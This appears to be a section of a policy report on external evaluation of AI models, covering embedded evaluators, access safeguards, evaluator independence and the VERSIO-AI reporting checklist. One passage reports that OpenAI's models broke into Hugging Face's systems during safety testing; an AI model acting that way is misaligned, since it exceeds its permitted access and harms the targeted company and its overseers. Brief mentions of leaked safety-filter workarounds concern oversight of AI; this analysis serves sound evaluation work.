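### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

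Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late for some risks. During safety testing in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in, which happened earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators could give the public a much better idea of what companies' internal models can do, but that is not their main task. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that they first assess the monitoring, permissions and security controls of AI agents inside the company, and whether models behave as intended. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. If those reports leave out capability scores and the settings used to produce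 them, they may improve safety without correcting many outside estimates.

### Misuse, trade secrets and cost

Companies have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators might also leak ways around safety filters, or use token probabilities to work out a model's size and design. Bucknall and Trager add that competitors can cheaply copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, so even ordinary access carries some risk.

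Most of the proposed safeguards keep the model's weights on the developer's servers. A company can give evaluators temporary accounts, log what they do, and require confidentiality agreements. For the most sensitive work, evaluators can use a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

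Casper and colleagues describe another option, in which auditors write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. This protects the model, but the auditors would need a way to confirm that the developer ran the tests as written.

Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire from one another. But auditors who work for several companies can also carry knowledge between them. Bucknall and Trager recommend giving each researcher only the access a project requires, and giving more sensitive access to those who have earned more trust. An independent board could make these decisions.

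Access also costs both AI companies and evaluators money. Companies need staff to set up accounts and answer questions, though standard terms would save some negotiation. Evaluators need computing power and suitable tests. One evaluation company told Axios that a realistic hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running the model.

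### Dependence on the companies

Evaluators who need a company's permission have a reason not to annoy it. Lawrence Chan, by then a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributed short testing periods and limited API access to this.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, that payment must not depend on the findings, and that evaluators should have full editorial control. It also says that companies should use several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, and that evaluators should disclose what access they had and on what terms. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

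These rules deal with ownership and payment better than with access. An evaluator with no financial ties to a company may still soften a report for fear of losing access. If a company had to accept evaluators chosen by a regulator or an independent body, it could not punish an evaluator for a critical report by choosing someone else next time. US financial auditing is a partial precedent, since the law restricts auditors' conflicts of interest and a public board sets their standards.

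### The VERSIO-AI checklist

*Frontier Lag* found that few papers fully describe their test set-up. To fix this, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Medical journals already have reporting guidelines for AI, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, but according to *Frontier Lag*, none covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers simply try an existing model on a practical task.

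The next table applies the checklist to an invented study behind the claim "AI fails at hospital scheduling". The model, Corvid 3 mini, is also invented. Asterisks mark the three core items.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1* | Exact model version | Corvid 3 mini, version 2026-03-10 |
| 2 | Provider and access method | The developer's API |
| 3 | Dates of the test | 4–8 May 2026 |
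| 4 | Position in the model family, and why the researchers chose it | The smaller of two models, chosen for its price |
| 5* | Kind of capability claimed, consistent with the model tested | What this small model can do, with no claim about the frontier |
| 6 | Comparison | Three hospital schedulers |
| 7* | Reasoning mode | Off |
| 8 | Reasoning effort or budget | Does not apply |
| 9 | Tools and search | None |
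| 10 | Scaffold and number of turns | No scaffold, one request per problem |
| 11 | Prompting strategy | One plain prompt, with the full text in an appendix |
| 12 | Sampling settings and number of runs | Temperature 1, one run per problem |
| 13 | Whether the conclusion matches the evidence | It covers only this model in these settings |

"AI fails at hospital scheduling" would then become:

> In May 2026, Corvid 3 mini (version 2026-03-10) produced a valid schedule for 44 of 200 hospital shift problems. It was given one plain prompt and one attempt per problem through the API, with reasoning off and no tools, at $0.02 per problem. No answer reached the output limit. Three hospital schedulers working together solved 180 of the same problems. The larger Corvid 3 was available but not tested.

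That is too long for a headline, but "Small AI model solves 22% of hospital schedules with reasoning off" would fit. The example also includes the cost and whether any answer was cut short. None of the 13 item titles explicitly covers either, although both can change how a reader interprets a failure.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that most papers could report the core items in about 500 characters, or two sentences. They want journals to reject papers that lack this information before sending them out for review. The checklist's separate specification would reject papers that omit the model version or the test date, but the test date is not a core item in *Frontier Lag*. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules.

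The date deserves to be a core item. Even with an exact version, readers need it to know which better models were available.

Complete reporting does not make a test better. Corvid 3 mini still scores 22%, and nobody has learned what it could do with reasoning on. The *Frontier Lag* audit records whether a paper describes its prompting strategy, not whether the strategy is good. A complete checklist could make a weak test look more rigorous than it is. Having to explain the choice of a small model might persuade some researchers to test a larger one as well, but only if they could afford it. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also suggest that research funders pay for API access.

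### Reporting a curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how performance changes with the computing power a model uses, instead of giving a single score. They also want evaluators to describe their procedures and compare models over the same range of computing budgets. Readers could then find the results for budgets like their own. Results at the high end show what a rich company or a government could achieve, and results at the low end show what people with little money could achieve.

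In the earlier scheduling example, a report listing the score and price of all four configurations would let a hospital see what its budget could buy. Reporting only the first score would make the system look useless, and reporting only the last would mislead anyone who couldn't afford the most expensive configuration.

A curve requires a large maximum budget, which many academics don't have. But any tester can report how many tokens each success took, so readers can see whether many successes came close to the limit.

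### Has any of this changed practice?

As of early 2024, known voluntary audits of leading private models had mostly relied on black-box access, according to Casper and colleagues. By late 2026, METR had employee-like access at Anthropic. This shift followed public promises by company leaders, and there is no good evidence of how much the earlier research proposals contributed. It is also too early to judge the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

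Reporting has improved only slightly. In *Frontier Lag*, the share of full texts that gave every applicable configuration detail rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 1.2% in 2025 and 3.0% in early 2026. Those papers appeared too early for VERSIO-AI to have influenced them. The audit found no clear trend in the share that gave a test date, which was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding.

AI companies now disclose less about their models, by one measure. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index as cited in *Frontier Lag*. Researchers can't report a model's exact version or settings if the company doesn't reveal them.

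Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. They acknowledge that the repeat audit could show whether papers had moved closer to the frontier, but that finding out whether the checklist was the reason would take a separate study.
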